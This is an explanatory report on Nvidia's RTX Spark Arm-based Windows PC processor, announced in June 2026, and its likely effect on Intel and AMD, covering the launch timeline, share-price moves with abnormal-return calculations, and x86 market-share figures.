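# Intel and AMD after Nvidia's June 2026 entry into Windows PC processors

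## What Nvidia announced and why it concerns Intel and AMD

On 1 June 2026 in Taipei, Nvidia, the dominant supplier of chips for AI data centers, unveiled RTX Spark, a processor for Windows PCs. Intel and AMD have supplied the processors in most Windows PCs for decades, and the shares of both fell that day. The first RTX Spark laptops went on sale in mid-October. Whether investors were right to worry depends on how tightly software ties Windows users to Intel's and AMD's chips, how good the new chip is, how many people want what it does best, and how much of the two companies' income comes from PCs.

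### Processors and instruction sets

A PC's processor runs a program by fetching its instructions from memory and carrying them out, billions every second. An instruction might add two numbers, copy a value, or compare two values and jump to another part of the program depending on the result. Most PCs also have a graphics processor, which does many similar calculations at once. Engineers developed graphics processors to draw images, but the same kind of arithmetic suits AI models, which is how Nvidia became the world's most valuable company.

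Intel and AMD sell server processors and client processors, the industry's term for processors in laptops and desktops. RTX Spark competes only with the client processors.

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can execute, along with the pattern of bits that stands for each. Programmers usually write in a language such as C++ instead, and a tool called a compiler translates their code into the commands of one particular instruction set. The translated program can't run directly on a processor with a different instruction set, because the same bits may stand for a different command there or for no command at all.

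Intel and AMD processors use the x86 instruction set, which Intel introduced in 1978. The rival instruction set belongs to Arm, a British company that licenses it and its own processor core designs to other chipmakers. Apple's current Macs and nearly every smartphone use Arm.

Windows PCs ended up on x86 partly by accident. IBM chose an Intel x86 chip for its Personal Computer of 1981 and wanted a second supplier, so Intel licensed the design to AMD. Other manufacturers copied IBM's machine, and Microsoft sold them all the same operating system. Developers then compiled their programs for x86 because their customers had x86 machines, and customers kept buying x86 machines because their programs ran on them. Intel and AMD also hold the important x86 patents and license them to each other. In practice, a newcomer to Windows processors has therefore had to use a different instruction set, for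 which existing Windows programs were not compiled.

Microsoft partly solves that problem with Windows on Arm, a version of Windows for Arm processors. It includes an emulator, a program that translates x86 software into Arm instructions as the software runs, though this makes the software somewhat slower. Microsoft and the phone-chip company Qualcomm have already tried to sell Arm-based Windows PCs this way, with little success. Apple did far better when it moved the Mac from Intel's chips to its own Arm-based ones, but Apple makes both the computer and the operating system, so it could stop selling Intel-based Macs. Microsoft can't make Dell or Lenovo stop selling x86 PCs.

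### The announcement

RTX Spark joins an Arm-based processor of up to 20 cores and an Nvidia graphics processor in one package, with a single pool of memory that both of them use. It runs Windows on Arm, and its main selling point is that it can run large AI models on the PC itself, without sending the work to a data center. (The first version also goes by the name N1X.)

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, presented the chip on 1 June in a keynote at Nvidia's own event in Taipei. Most reports place the launch at Computex, the city's big computer trade show, but that ran from 2 to 5 June. Some American accounts date the keynote to 31 May because of the time difference.

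Huang said that Microsoft and Nvidia "are going to reinvent the PC", according to the Associated Press report *Jensen Huang says Nvidia is ‘reinventing the personal computer’* (Chan and Wu, 2026). In Nvidia's press release (NVIDIA, 2026), he said that after forty years of launching applications, clicking and typing, people will now ask the PC to do the work, and it will do it. AI agents are supposed to make this possible. These are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as finding and fixing the bugs in a website.

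That release does not mention Intel or AMD, and the danger to them follows indirectly from Huang's claim about what people will use a PC for. If he is right, buyers will start choosing a PC by how well it runs AI models, which depends mostly on the graphics processor and memory, where Nvidia is strongest. Otherwise, RTX Spark is a fast laptop chip with a compatibility handicap, and Intel and AMD have outcompeted chips with that handicap before.

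Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to make Arm-based PC chips in major new challenge to Intel* (2023), a Reuters story, had already reported that Nvidia had "quietly begun designing" Arm-based processors for Windows. It traced the project to Microsoft, which was helping several chip companies design such processors to compete with the Mac, because Apple had nearly doubled its share of the PC market in the three years after its own switch to Arm. Huang said the collaboration had lasted three years, according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia launches new chip to bring AI directly to personal computers* (2026).

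Six PC makers signed up for the first wave: ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Microsoft, with its Surface line. Acer and GIGABYTE were to follow. The list may worry Intel and AMD because these companies are their customers, but a PC maker risks little by joining, since it adds a model or two and keeps selling everything else. Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) names eight RTX Spark laptops across the six makers, most from ranges for designers, video editors and similar buyers. TechRepublic's *Nvidia, Microsoft Launch RTX Spark PCs for AI Agents* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia eventually plans over 30 laptops and 10 desktops.

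Nvidia said it would start with premium PCs and release cheaper versions later. When orders opened in October, the cheapest laptop cost $2,599. Few people spend that much on a PC, so the first generation can take only a limited number of sales from Intel and AMD, although those sales are among the more profitable. Only the cheaper versions could threaten the bulk of the two companies' PC business, and Nvidia gave no date for them at the launch.

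### Bloomberg's "stranglehold"

Much of the coverage took its tone from two Bloomberg articles. *Nvidia Is Taking On Intel and AMD With AI Chip for Computers* (2026), published on launch day, called RTX Spark a chip "aimed at loosening the stranglehold of Intel Corp. technology" in the PC market. Three days later, *Nvidia’s RTX Spark sets up fight over the soul of Windows PCs* (Savov, 2026) predicted a "fascinating confrontation" in the autumn.

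The first story refers to the stranglehold of Intel technology, meaning x86, which AMD's processors also use. Nvidia is therefore challenging AMD as well as Intel, even though AMD has spent most of its history trying to loosen Intel's grip. The phrase "aimed at" describes an intention. Bloomberg did not report that the grip had loosened, and it could not have done so on 1 June, because nobody could buy the chip.

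Bloomberg says Nvidia differs from earlier challengers. A fuller version of its launch story, which the Miami Herald ran as *Nvidia taking on Intel, AMD with new AI chip for computers*, notes that Nvidia's earlier attempt at PC processors fizzled out more than a decade ago. This time Nvidia can put more resources into the effort than any competitor. Its sales in the latest quarter roughly matched the combined sales of Intel and AMD for the whole previous year. Bloomberg also says Arm chips are much more power-efficient than x86 chips but have lagged in software compatibility.

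Nvidia has the resources to avoid one common reason newcomers fail, which is running out of money or patience before developers adapt their programs. That doesn't show that people will buy PCs with its processors. Microsoft and Qualcomm were not short of money either, and Bloomberg describes the impact of their joint effort as limited.

Nvidia declined to support its efficiency claim by comparing RTX Spark with existing machines until the new ones were ready for sale. This is fairly normal for a launch months ahead of the product, but everyone who judged the chip in June, including investors, had no independent measurements of its speed or battery life against an Intel or AMD laptop.

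Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence emphasized different but compatible points. Kunjan Sobhani and Oscar Hernandez Tejada thought Nvidia would probably start from a negligible share and "quickly capture significant share from companies such as AMD and Intel", though Savov's article gives no figures to support this forecast. Their colleague Steven Tseng saw Nvidia as trying to redefine the AI PC, a marketing term for a PC that runs AI on the device. Tseng said many machines now sold as AI PCs still rely heavily on AI in the cloud and are hard to tell from ordinary premium PCs. He also called execution "the key risk".

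Strong sales of Nvidia's PC chips would not necessarily mean losses for Intel and AMD. The PC market has historically grown by low single-digit percentages a year, so a chip that sells well mostly displaces some other chip, but that chip may not be Intel's or AMD's. If someone buys an RTX Spark laptop instead of a MacBook Pro, Intel and AMD lose no sale. If the buyer would otherwise have chosen a creator's laptop with an Intel processor and a separate Nvidia graphics chip, Intel loses a sale and Nvidia supplies both parts instead of only the graphics chip. The second case should worry Intel and AMD, but a headline sales figure for RTX Spark would not distinguish it from the first.

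Nvidia is Intel's partner as well as its competitor. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the two companies planned to develop chips together, including PC chips that combine Intel's processors with Nvidia's graphics. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, called Nvidia "a good friend" during Computex week. He may have been polite, but Nvidia does have a stake in Intel's survival, and it has no such arrangement with AMD.

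### Timeline

Most of the evidence that was missing in June arrived in the autumn, and it matters which evidence came when.

- 1 June 2026: Huang unveils RTX Spark in Taipei. The same keynote promotes Vera, Nvidia's new processor for data centers, which Huang calls "our new major growth driver". Vera threatens Intel's and AMD's server business, so anyone who explains that day's share prices by RTX Spark alone is leaving out a second piece of bad news.
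- 3 September: At the IFA electronics show in Berlin, Nvidia narrows its promise of "this fall" to October, as Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Packing 1 Petaflop Of Local AI*, reported.
- 7 October: Orders open, with shipping to begin on the 16th, according to Roach (2026), in *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*.
- 15 October: The first reviews of the chip appear, a day ahead of reviews of complete laptops. Endicott (2026), in *Here's what reviewers are saying about NVIDIA's RTX Spark*, summed up the early impressions as strong AI performance and a surprisingly polished first generation.
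- 16 October: Sales begin. Nvidia lists laptops from all six of the original makers, as Gibson (2026), in *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops*, reported. The laptop reviews are largely favorable, and the comparison that reviewers reach for is Apple's: a second roundup, by Endicott (2026), in *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers*, has it in the headline.
- Late October onward: Intel and AMD begin to report their third-quarter results.
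- 18 November: Compact desktops go on sale from ASUS, Dell and MSI. Those from HP and Microsoft, which the June announcement had also promised for the autumn, are still "on the way" along with Acer's and GIGABYTE's, according to Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*.

Intel's and AMD's third-quarter PC sales reveal little about whether Nvidia has hurt them, because the quarter ended in September, before RTX Spark laptops reached buyers. PC makers do order chips ahead, though, so a manufacturer preparing an RTX Spark model might already have ordered slightly fewer x86 chips. The companies' fourth-quarter forecasts are more informative, and the fourth-quarter accounts, due early in 2027, will be the first to cover a period when the laptops were on sale.

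### What to check

Whether Intel and AMD are in trouble depends on seven interdependent factors. For example, an excellent chip will win few customers if their programs run badly on it, and even a large loss of PC sales does limited damage to a company that earns most of its profit elsewhere.

1. Share prices: how much of the fall on 1 June is left after subtracting what the whole market and the other chip companies did that day.
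2. Market share: how large the x86 hold on Windows PCs really is, and whether a given figure counts chips or money, and includes Macs or leaves them out.
3. Software: which programs run on Arm directly, which need the emulator and how much speed they lose, and which don't run at all.
4. The chips: how RTX Spark compares in speed, battery life and price with the Intel or AMD laptop that the same buyer would otherwise choose.
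5. Demand: whether people pay extra to run AI on their own PC, as opposed to getting it with a machine they were going to buy anyway.
6. The accounts: what portion of each company's revenue and profit comes from client processors, and what losing a tenth of those sales, say, would do to the total.
7. The answers: which competing chips Intel and AMD already sell, which they have only promised, and what Intel's partnership with Nvidia is worth to it.

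## Reading the fall in Intel and AMD shares

Intel's shares closed at $109.33 on 1 June, down 4.7%, and AMD's closed at $510.13, down 1.2%. Many articles give a larger fall for AMD, because journalists wrote them before trading ended. Even the closing figures are hard to interpret, because Intel's share price often moved that much in a day that spring and RTX Spark was one of several things investors had to react to.

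### Sorting the figures by time of day

American stock exchanges are open from 9:30 am to 4 pm New York time, and some investors trade before and after those hours. News reports usually compare the latest price with the previous session's close, so the percentage in an article depends on when the reporter checked the price. Huang gave the keynote while it was still Sunday in New York, so the first reaction in American shares came before Monday's open.

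Cherney and Lee (2026) reported those first moves for Reuters, and Chan and Wu reported early trading. The 10:25 prices below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The afternoon figures come from *Wall St flutters higher amid tech gains, Middle East developments* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Most of the closing figures come from a later version of that report, *Wall St ends higher, boosted by tech gains, US-Iran peace hopes* (2026). AMD's close comes from StatMuse's daily price record (2026).

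| New York time, 1 June | Intel | AMD | Qualcomm | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open | down nearly 4% | down nearly 4% | down almost 7% | – |
| Early trading | down over 3% | down over 3% | – | up nearly 4% |
| 10:25 am | −4.9% | −3.5% | – | +4.8% |
| 2:41 pm | −4.4% | – | −8.2% | +5.8% |
| Close | −4.7% | −1.2% | −8.8% | +6.3% |

AMD's lowest price of the day was $486.80, 5.7% below Friday's close of $516.10, so a headline reporting a 5% or 6% fall could have been accurate at the time of writing. A Reuters update, which ARY News ran as *Nvidia launches new chip to bring AI directly to personal computers* (2026), reported falls of between 4.9% and 8.5% for AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. By the close, AMD had recovered about four fifths of its loss, while Intel had recovered very little.

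Intel fell from $114.68 at the close on Friday 29 May to $109.33 on Monday, according to the daily price table in Fund Library's *Intel Corporation* (2026). MarketBeat (2026) gives the same Monday close.

Price tables can mislead too. Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026) gives the same AMD close as StatMuse but shows a 1.99% gain for 1 June, because its percentage-change column compares the close with that morning's opening price, $500.16. AMD did rise during the session, but it opened 3.1% down, and the column leaves out the overnight reaction to the keynote.

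MEXC's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock* (2026) contains a worse error. It reports that Intel fell 5.14%, AMD 0.38% and Nvidia 1.45% on the day of the launch. The price records show those falls for Intel and AMD on Friday 29 May, so the article describes the session before the keynote. Anyone who relies on it will conclude that investors disliked Nvidia's announcement, when Nvidia's shares in fact rose 6.3%.

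### Comparing companies that stood to gain or lose

If RTX Spark moved share prices, the companies involved in making it should have risen and the suppliers of competing processors should have fallen, which is roughly what happened.

Arm, whose instruction set the chip uses, rose 16%, according to Financial News (2026). MediaTek, which helped design the chip, gained more than 5% in Taiwan, according to Morningstar's *Arm's stock may be the biggest beneficiary of Nvidia's new AI effort*. Among the PC makers, Dell rose 11% and HP 8.5%, according to the Substack newsletter samuel6788, and Lenovo closed more than 5% higher in Hong Kong.

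Some of these gains had other causes. Dell had reported strong results the week before, which suggested high demand for its AI servers. Arm's shares had already more than tripled in 2026, so investors were ready to bid them up sharply on good news. The gains in MediaTek and Lenovo are easier to interpret in one respect, because their home exchanges closed before New York opened and Monday's American trading could not have influenced them.

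Dell's and HP's shares rose, which suggests that investors expected RTX Spark to bring them additional or more profitable sales. The share prices can't show how many of those sales would come at Intel's or AMD's expense.

### Working out the abnormal return

If Intel's shares fall 5% on a day when those of every other chip company fall 5%, there is probably no news about Intel to find. Economists deal with this by subtracting the move that the rest of the market would lead them to expect. They call the remainder the abnormal return:

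abnormal return = actual return − (sensitivity × index return)

A stock's sensitivity to an index, also called beta, is the percentage the stock typically moves when the index moves 1%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index is suitable here. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor* describes it as a group of companies that mainly design, distribute, make or sell semiconductors, with larger companies generally having more weight.

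For Intel on 1 June, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The actual return is the change in price divided by the earlier price: (109.33 − 114.68) / 114.68 = −4.67%.
2. The index rose 1.1% that day.
3. Assume a sensitivity of 1, so that Intel would normally have risen 1.1% as well.
4. The abnormal return is −4.67% − (1 × 1.1%), or about −5.8%.

The same calculation gives about −2.3% for AMD. If the sensitivity is 1.5 instead, the results are −6.3% for Intel and −2.8% for AMD. The choice of sensitivity makes little difference here because the index barely moved. On a day when the index moved 10%, the same change in sensitivity would shift each result by five percentage points.

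To estimate the sensitivity properly, one would plot the stock's daily returns against the index's over about six months ending before the announcement, then measure the slope of the best-fitting line. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database has the daily index values on its page *PHLX Semiconductor (NASDAQSOX)* (2025).

A beta is valid only for the index it was measured against, and stock websites normally use a broad index such as the S&P 500. MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Trading Down 1.2%* lists a beta of 2.50 for AMD. The S&P 500 rose 0.26% on 1 June, so that beta gives AMD an abnormal return of about −1.8%. Wrongly applying it to the chip index's 1.1% rise would give −3.9%, more than twice as large.

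The chip index is also an imperfect benchmark. Its 30 members include Nvidia, Intel and AMD, according to Investing.com's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*, so the announcement itself moved the index. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, its 6.3% gain would account for 0.63 points of the 1.1% rise. The other members would have risen about 0.5% on average, and Intel's abnormal return measured against them would shrink to about −5.2%. A group of chip companies with no PC business would be a better benchmark.

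#### Whether a fall of this size is unusual

Intel's shares were so volatile at the time that an abnormal return of −5.8% was close to a typical daily move. AlphaQuery's *Intel Corporation (INTC)* (2026) puts their volatility over the 150 trading days to 18 June at 0.8876, or 89% a year. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of 5.6%. Intel's shares moved by more than 4.67% in six of the 19 sessions from 4 to 29 May, before RTX Spark was announced.

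By the usual statistical convention, a one-day move is strong evidence of something unusual only if it is at least about twice the typical size, which for Intel would be about 11%. Strictly, the test should use the typical abnormal return, which is smaller than the typical total move because the index explains part of that move. Even if the typical abnormal return were only 4%, Intel's fall would still be below the threshold, which would be about 8%.

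Intel's price chart alone therefore wouldn't reveal that anything happened on 1 June. The better evidence is that Intel, AMD and Qualcomm all dropped before the open, right after the keynote, while Arm and Nvidia's PC partners rose. RTX Spark probably pushed Intel's shares down, but the day's prices don't allow a confident estimate of how far.

### Other news that reached investors that day

Subtracting the index removes news that affected chip companies in general. It doesn't remove other news about Intel or AMD.

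Vera, the data-center processor from the same keynote, is the hardest case because daily prices cannot separate the effects of two announcements made within the same hour or two.

The US Commerce Department had also tightened its export rules on Sunday. Its new guidance requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. This was bad news for Nvidia and AMD, but mattered less to Intel, which sells far fewer such chips. Nvidia had the most to lose from the rule, yet its shares rose strongly, so the rule probably wasn't the main influence on share prices that day.

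AMD also had good news. MarketBeat mentions new desktop processors, progress in producing AMD's next server chips and a $10 billion commitment to AI infrastructure in Taiwan. Barclays raised its target for AMD's share price from $500 to $665 that Monday. This news may have helped AMD's shares recover during the session. Their 1.2% fall at the close could mean that investors saw little danger in RTX Spark, or that they saw a fair amount but other news offset it.

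An index of software companies rose 4.3% that day, according to the closing report in the Miami Herald, after heavy selling earlier in the year, when investors feared that AI would disrupt the companies' business. One portfolio manager linked part of the rebound to Nvidia's comments that software is part of the solution. Microsoft rose 2.3%, less than the index, so its gain is weaker evidence of how investors viewed RTX Spark than is commonly claimed.

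Investors were also worried about the war with Iran. Oil prices jumped after reports that Tehran was halting indirect talks with Washington, and only two of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose. Technology was one of them, so worry about the war probably explains little of Intel's fall.

### What the fall measures

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. The change in price multiplied by the number of shares is the change in the value of the whole company.

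Intel (2026) reported 5,026 million shares outstanding as of 17 April. The price record shows a fall of $5.35 a share, so Intel lost about $26.9 billion in market value. Working backward from the rounded figure of 4.7% gives a less precise result of $5.39 a share and about $27.1 billion. MarketBeat put AMD's market value after the fall at $831.8 billion, which implies about 1,631 million shares and a loss of roughly $9.7 billion.

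The $27 billion fall in Intel's market value is roughly an estimate of all the profits Intel would miss in future years, with later profits counting for less. Intel hadn't lost any revenue to RTX Spark on 1 June, because nobody could buy an RTX Spark PC until October. If investors want a return of 8% a year, for example, $27 billion is worth the same as about $2.2 billion of profit every year forever. The fall could equally reflect a one-in-ten chance of a loss ten times as large. The share price reflects only the average of such possibilities, and investors may have been wrong about them.

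The fall also reflects only the news that investors did not expect. Reuters had reported in 2023 that Nvidia was designing processors for Windows PCs, so anyone who believed the report had almost three years to sell. If many investors already expected the chip, its total effect on Intel's value was larger than the fall on launch day.

Cherney and Lee describe Nvidia as a $5 trillion company, so its 6.3% rise added roughly $300 billion to its market value, about eight times what Intel and AMD lost together. Most of that gain must reflect investors' hopes for something other than profits won from the two companies, perhaps Vera, a larger PC market, or AI chips in general.

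The losses were smaller than the more dramatic commentary would imply. MEXC quotes Stephen Wu, founder of the investment firm Carthage Capital, who called RTX Spark an "existential threat" to current laptop processors and named Intel and AMD as "the immediate casualties". Intel lost about 5% of its market value on the day and AMD a little over 1%. Both companies have other businesses, so their shares could keep some value even if their PC sales collapsed, but investors who took Wu's view seriously would have sold AMD for considerably less than $510.

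### Qualcomm's larger fall

Qualcomm's shares fell 8.8%, almost twice as much as Intel's, and several writers concluded that Qualcomm is the company RTX Spark really threatens. Moadel (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies 5% on RTX Spark Launch as Qualcomm Falls 7%*, placed Nvidia "directly inside Qualcomm's home PC market". Qualcomm's Snapdragon X processors, like RTX Spark, run Windows on Arm. Until June, a PC maker that wanted an Arm processor for a Windows laptop had little choice but Qualcomm.

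This describes the products correctly, but the share prices are weak evidence for it. Losing a small part of a company's business can't by itself explain a large percentage fall in its shares. Qualcomm earns most of its money from phone chips. If PCs made up, say, 5% of its value, losing the entire PC business would lower the share price by 5%. Investors must also have given up some hope of future growth, or sold for another reason.

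Qualcomm's shares had reached a record $259.92 the previous Friday, 44.7% above their April close, and Insider Monkey attributes part of Monday's fall to investors taking profits. Shares that have risen so quickly can fall sharply on moderately bad news. Qualcomm was also promoting its own AI plans to investors at Computex, and Stocktwits' *QCOM Stock Slides Premarket* says Nvidia's announcements overshadowed them.

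Intel and AMD may lose more sales to Nvidia than Qualcomm does, even though Qualcomm looks like Nvidia's nearest rival in technology. Chips that share an instruction set can still appeal to different buyers. Someone willing to spend $2,599 on an RTX Spark laptop for video editing would more likely have considered a MacBook Pro, or an Intel or AMD laptop with a separate Nvidia graphics chip, than a thin Snapdragon machine. Qualcomm could even benefit if Nvidia persuades more developers to compile their programs for Arm, since those programs would also run on Snapdragon laptops.

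### The rest of June

AMD's shares were back above their pre-announcement price after one more day of trading, but Intel's did not recover until 11 June. Between those dates, both fell much further than they had on 1 June, for reasons that had little to do with PCs.

| Close | Intel | AMD | Chip index that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | $114.68 | $516.10 | – |
| 1 June | $109.33 | $510.13 | +1.1% |
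| 2 June | $107.93 | $521.54 | – |
| 5 June | $99.17 | $466.38 | −10% |
| 8 June | $110.27 | $490.33 | +5.6% |
| 11 June | $116.96 | $488.45 | – |
| 18 June | $133.99 | $537.37 | – |

On Friday 5 June the chip index had its worst day since March 2020. Wallstreetcn's *U.S. Chip Stocks Lose Over $1 Trillion in Market Value* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts about demand for AI chips and to strong employment data, which made higher interest rates more likely. Nvidia alone lost more than $300 billion in market value, roughly what it had gained that Monday.

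*Qualcomm Stock Drops 11% on Nvidia AI PC News* (Estrada, 2026) nevertheless attributed Qualcomm's fall that Friday to RTX Spark. But with a sensitivity of 1, Qualcomm's abnormal return was −11% − (−10%), or about −1%, compared with −1.3% for Intel and −0.9% for AMD. Almost the whole drop was common to the industry, and the RTX Spark news was already four days old.

Intel's rebound on Monday 8 June had its own cause. According to that day's edition of Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, Intel shares rose 11.2%, twice as much as the chip index, after The Information reported that Alphabet and Nvidia were considering Intel as a backup supplier of chips. Nvidia, already an Intel shareholder, had thus helped lift the shares a week after helping push them down. The report concerned Intel's business of making chips for other companies, not whether people would keep buying Intel laptops.

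Intel and AMD shares continued to recover along with the rest of the industry. Barchart (2026) reported that Intel's shares jumped again on 22 June as the chip index reached a record. AMD closed that day at $551.63, 7% above its price before the announcement. Intel's highest close of the year, reached in June, was $140.94 according to Equibles' *INTC · Intel Corp* (2026), about 23% above its price on 29 May.

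Investors may still have been worried about RTX Spark even though Intel's shares rose. If they thought the chip would reduce Intel's value by 5%, but enthusiasm for AI chips and Intel's factories added 30%, the shares would still have risen. Adding up daily abnormal returns over the month doesn't isolate the chip's effect, because random movements add up too. With a typical daily move of 5.6%, the typical movement over the 15 sessions from 1 to 22 June is 5.6% multiplied by the square root of 15, or about 22%. A 5% effect can't be distinguished from random movements of that size.

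The same difficulty applies later in the year. Intel's shares fell far more in late October than they had in June, and on 3 November they closed about 57% below their June record, according to an article summary on M1 (2026). RTX Spark laptops had been on sale for less than three weeks, so the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that the laptops caused the fall.

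## Measuring the x86 hold on Windows PCs

Roughly 98% of new Windows PCs still have an Intel or AMD processor, though the figure could be a couple of points lower. Most market-share figures in the news show only how Intel and AMD split the x86 market, so they could stay the same no matter how many PC processors Nvidia sold.

### Who counts the chips

Most published market shares come from Mercury Research, which calculates them from the chip companies' reports and its own estimates. Its president, Dean McCarron, sends journalists a summary each quarter. Their articles give many percentages but few totals, so chip counts usually come from a second firm, Jon Peddie Research.

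For the third quarter of 2026, Mercury put AMD's share of server chips at 35.5%, according to Tróia (2026), in *Quota de processadores 2026*, while Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) has 34.1%. The two firms also differed on the last quarter of 2025. Mercury reported that x86 shipments had fallen from the previous quarter, while Jon Peddie Research reported 2.7% growth in client processors, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's desktop CPU market share climbs almost 10% from last year*. Mercury's total includes chips for game consoles, which were selling less and less, and this probably explains some of that gap. Following one firm's figures over time is safest, because its errors are likely to be similar from quarter to quarter.

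Both firms count shipments into the supply chain, as TechSpot's *AMD now ships more than 30% of x86 PC CPUs* (2026) notes for Mercury's data. A chip counts when Intel sends it to a PC maker or distributor, and it may then sit in a warehouse for months. *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026) reports that total shipments of x86 and Arm processors rose more than 10% in the second quarter of 2026. Jon Peddie Research says the industry rebuilt its inventories that quarter, so the increase doesn't mean that people bought 10% more computers.

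### Three correct answers for one quarter

For the first quarter of 2026, news reports variously gave AMD 30%, 32.6% and 38.1% of the x86 market. All three figures are correct.

The 30% covers chips for PCs and servers. The 32.6% also includes embedded chips, which go into equipment such as factory machines, and the chips AMD designs for the PlayStation and Xbox. Intel has no comparable console business, so counting consoles raises AMD's share for reasons unrelated to PCs. The figure in PC Gamer's *AMD now owns 38.1% of the overall x86 CPU market* is AMD's share of revenue, although the headline doesn't mention revenue.

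The best published count for judging RTX Spark covers only client processors, with laptops separated where possible because most of the first RTX Spark machines are laptops. Server shares are especially hard to compare because Intel includes processors for networking and storage equipment in its data-center figures and AMD doesn't. McCarron told Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*, that without that difference AMD's server share in the second quarter would have been 46.4% instead of 34.5%.

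Comparing unit share with revenue share shows whose chips cost more on average. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* gives both for the first quarter. In desktops, AMD had 33.2% of units and 37.6% of revenue, which leaves Intel with 66.8% and 62.4%. AMD's average price was therefore (37.6 / 33.2) / (62.4 / 66.8) = 1.21 times Intel's.

| First quarter of 2026 | AMD's unit share | AMD's revenue share | AMD's average price compared with Intel's |
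|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops | 33.2% | 37.6% | 21% higher |
| Laptops | 28.3% | 28.9% | 3% higher |
| All PCs | 29.6% | 31.4% | 9% higher |
| Servers | 33.2% | 46.2% | 73% higher |

Intel's and AMD's shares of an x86 market have to add up to 100%, so any other total points to a mistake. The same Tom's Hardware article gives Intel 71.7% of laptop revenue and AMD 28.9%, which add up to 100.6%. The 71.7% is Intel's unit share, and its revenue share must have been 71.1%.

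Unit share understates what Intel and AMD stand to lose, because Nvidia's RTX Spark competes for expensive laptops, which tend to contain expensive processors. But revenue share would exaggerate Nvidia's success, because the price of an RTX Spark chip includes a graphics processor. If Nvidia supplied 1% of PC processors at five times the average price of the others, it would have 5 / (99 + 5) = 4.8% of the revenue. Unit share is the better measure of how many buyers have switched.

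### Intel's share in 2026

The table shows Intel's share of x86 units by Mercury's count. AMD has essentially all the rest. The first-quarter figures come from HotHardware and Tom's Hardware, the second-quarter figures from Martin and Lilly, and the third-quarter figures from Tróia and from Lilly (2026), in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*.

| Intel's share of x86 units | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
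|---|---|---|---|---|
| All x86 chips | 72.9% | 67.4% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| PCs and servers | 75.6% | 70.0% | 69.3% | – |
| PCs | 75.9% | 70.4% | 69.7% | – |
| Desktops | 72.0% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| Laptops | 77.5% | 71.7% | 71.1% | below 71.1% |
| Servers | 72.8% | 66.8% | 65.5% | 64.5% |

The third-quarter figure for Intel's laptop share is an upper limit. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that AMD set another record in laptops, so Intel's share must have fallen below its second-quarter level.

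Intel's share of desktop chips rose five points in the third quarter, but its share of all x86 chips rose only 0.2 points. One reason is that desktops are a small part of the market. In the second quarter, Intel had 65.1% of desktop chips, 71.1% of laptop chips and 69.7% of PC chips overall, which implies that about 23% of PC chips went into desktops. A five-point gain in desktops therefore adds only about 1.2 points to Intel's share of PC chips, and Intel also lost share in laptops and servers in the third quarter.

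In August, Martin reported that Intel had fallen below 70% for the first time since 1995. He was referring to the count in the second row of the table, where Intel slipped from 70.0% to 69.3%. HotHardware's *AMD Desktop CPU Share Growth Challenges Intel's Dominance* reports that Intel was already at 69.1% in the third quarter of 2025 on the broader count, which includes consoles and embedded chips. The record is real, but the 0.7 points Intel lost went to AMD, so the drop has no bearing on whether x86 as a whole is losing Windows PCs.

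Two identical figures for Intel's share are also easy to confuse. Mercury reported 65.9% of all x86 chips in the second quarter, and Jon Peddie Research reported 65.9% of server chips in the third.

### Why an x86 table can't show Nvidia

RTX Spark is an Arm chip, so it doesn't appear in the rows above. Nvidia can affect these percentages only by taking more sales from one of the two companies than from the other.

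Suppose Intel sells 42 million PC processors in a quarter and AMD sells 18 million. Nvidia then wins 3 million buyers who would otherwise have chosen an x86 machine.

| Whose sales Nvidia takes | Intel's units | AMD's units | Intel's share of x86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (before Nvidia) | 42.0 million | 18.0 million | 70.0% |
| Both, in proportion to size | 39.9 million | 17.1 million | 70.0% |
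| Only Intel's | 39.0 million | 18.0 million | 68.4% |
| Only AMD's | 42.0 million | 15.0 million | 73.7% |

The x86 companies lose 5% of their sales in each of the last three rows. In the second row the table of shares doesn't change, and journalists would probably describe the last row as a comeback for Intel.

A count that includes Arm chips avoids this problem. Mercury's count put Intel at 64.2% of all microprocessors in the third quarter of 2025, according to Investing.com's *AMD and ARM gain market share as Intel slips* (2025). TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) also includes Arm suppliers, but only for AI PCs, which seems to mean PCs whose processor includes an NPU, a low-power unit for running small AI models. It gives Intel 56% of that market in 2025, in desktops and laptops alike, with Apple second and AMD third.

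Nvidia could appear in either of these tables, but both also include Apple. If Apple sells more Macs, Intel's share of all microprocessors goes down, even if every Windows buyer stays with x86.

### Estimating Windows on Arm

Mercury estimated that Arm chips made up 13.3% of client processors at the end of 2025, and x86 chips the other 86.7%. Most of the Arm chips were in Macs and Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, according to heise's *Processors*. The Arm estimate for the previous quarter was 13.6%, and Mercury gave no separate figure for Windows laptops with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, according to heise's *AMD takes further x86 market share from Intel*. Windows on Arm is the part of the Arm share left after subtracting Macs and Chromebooks.

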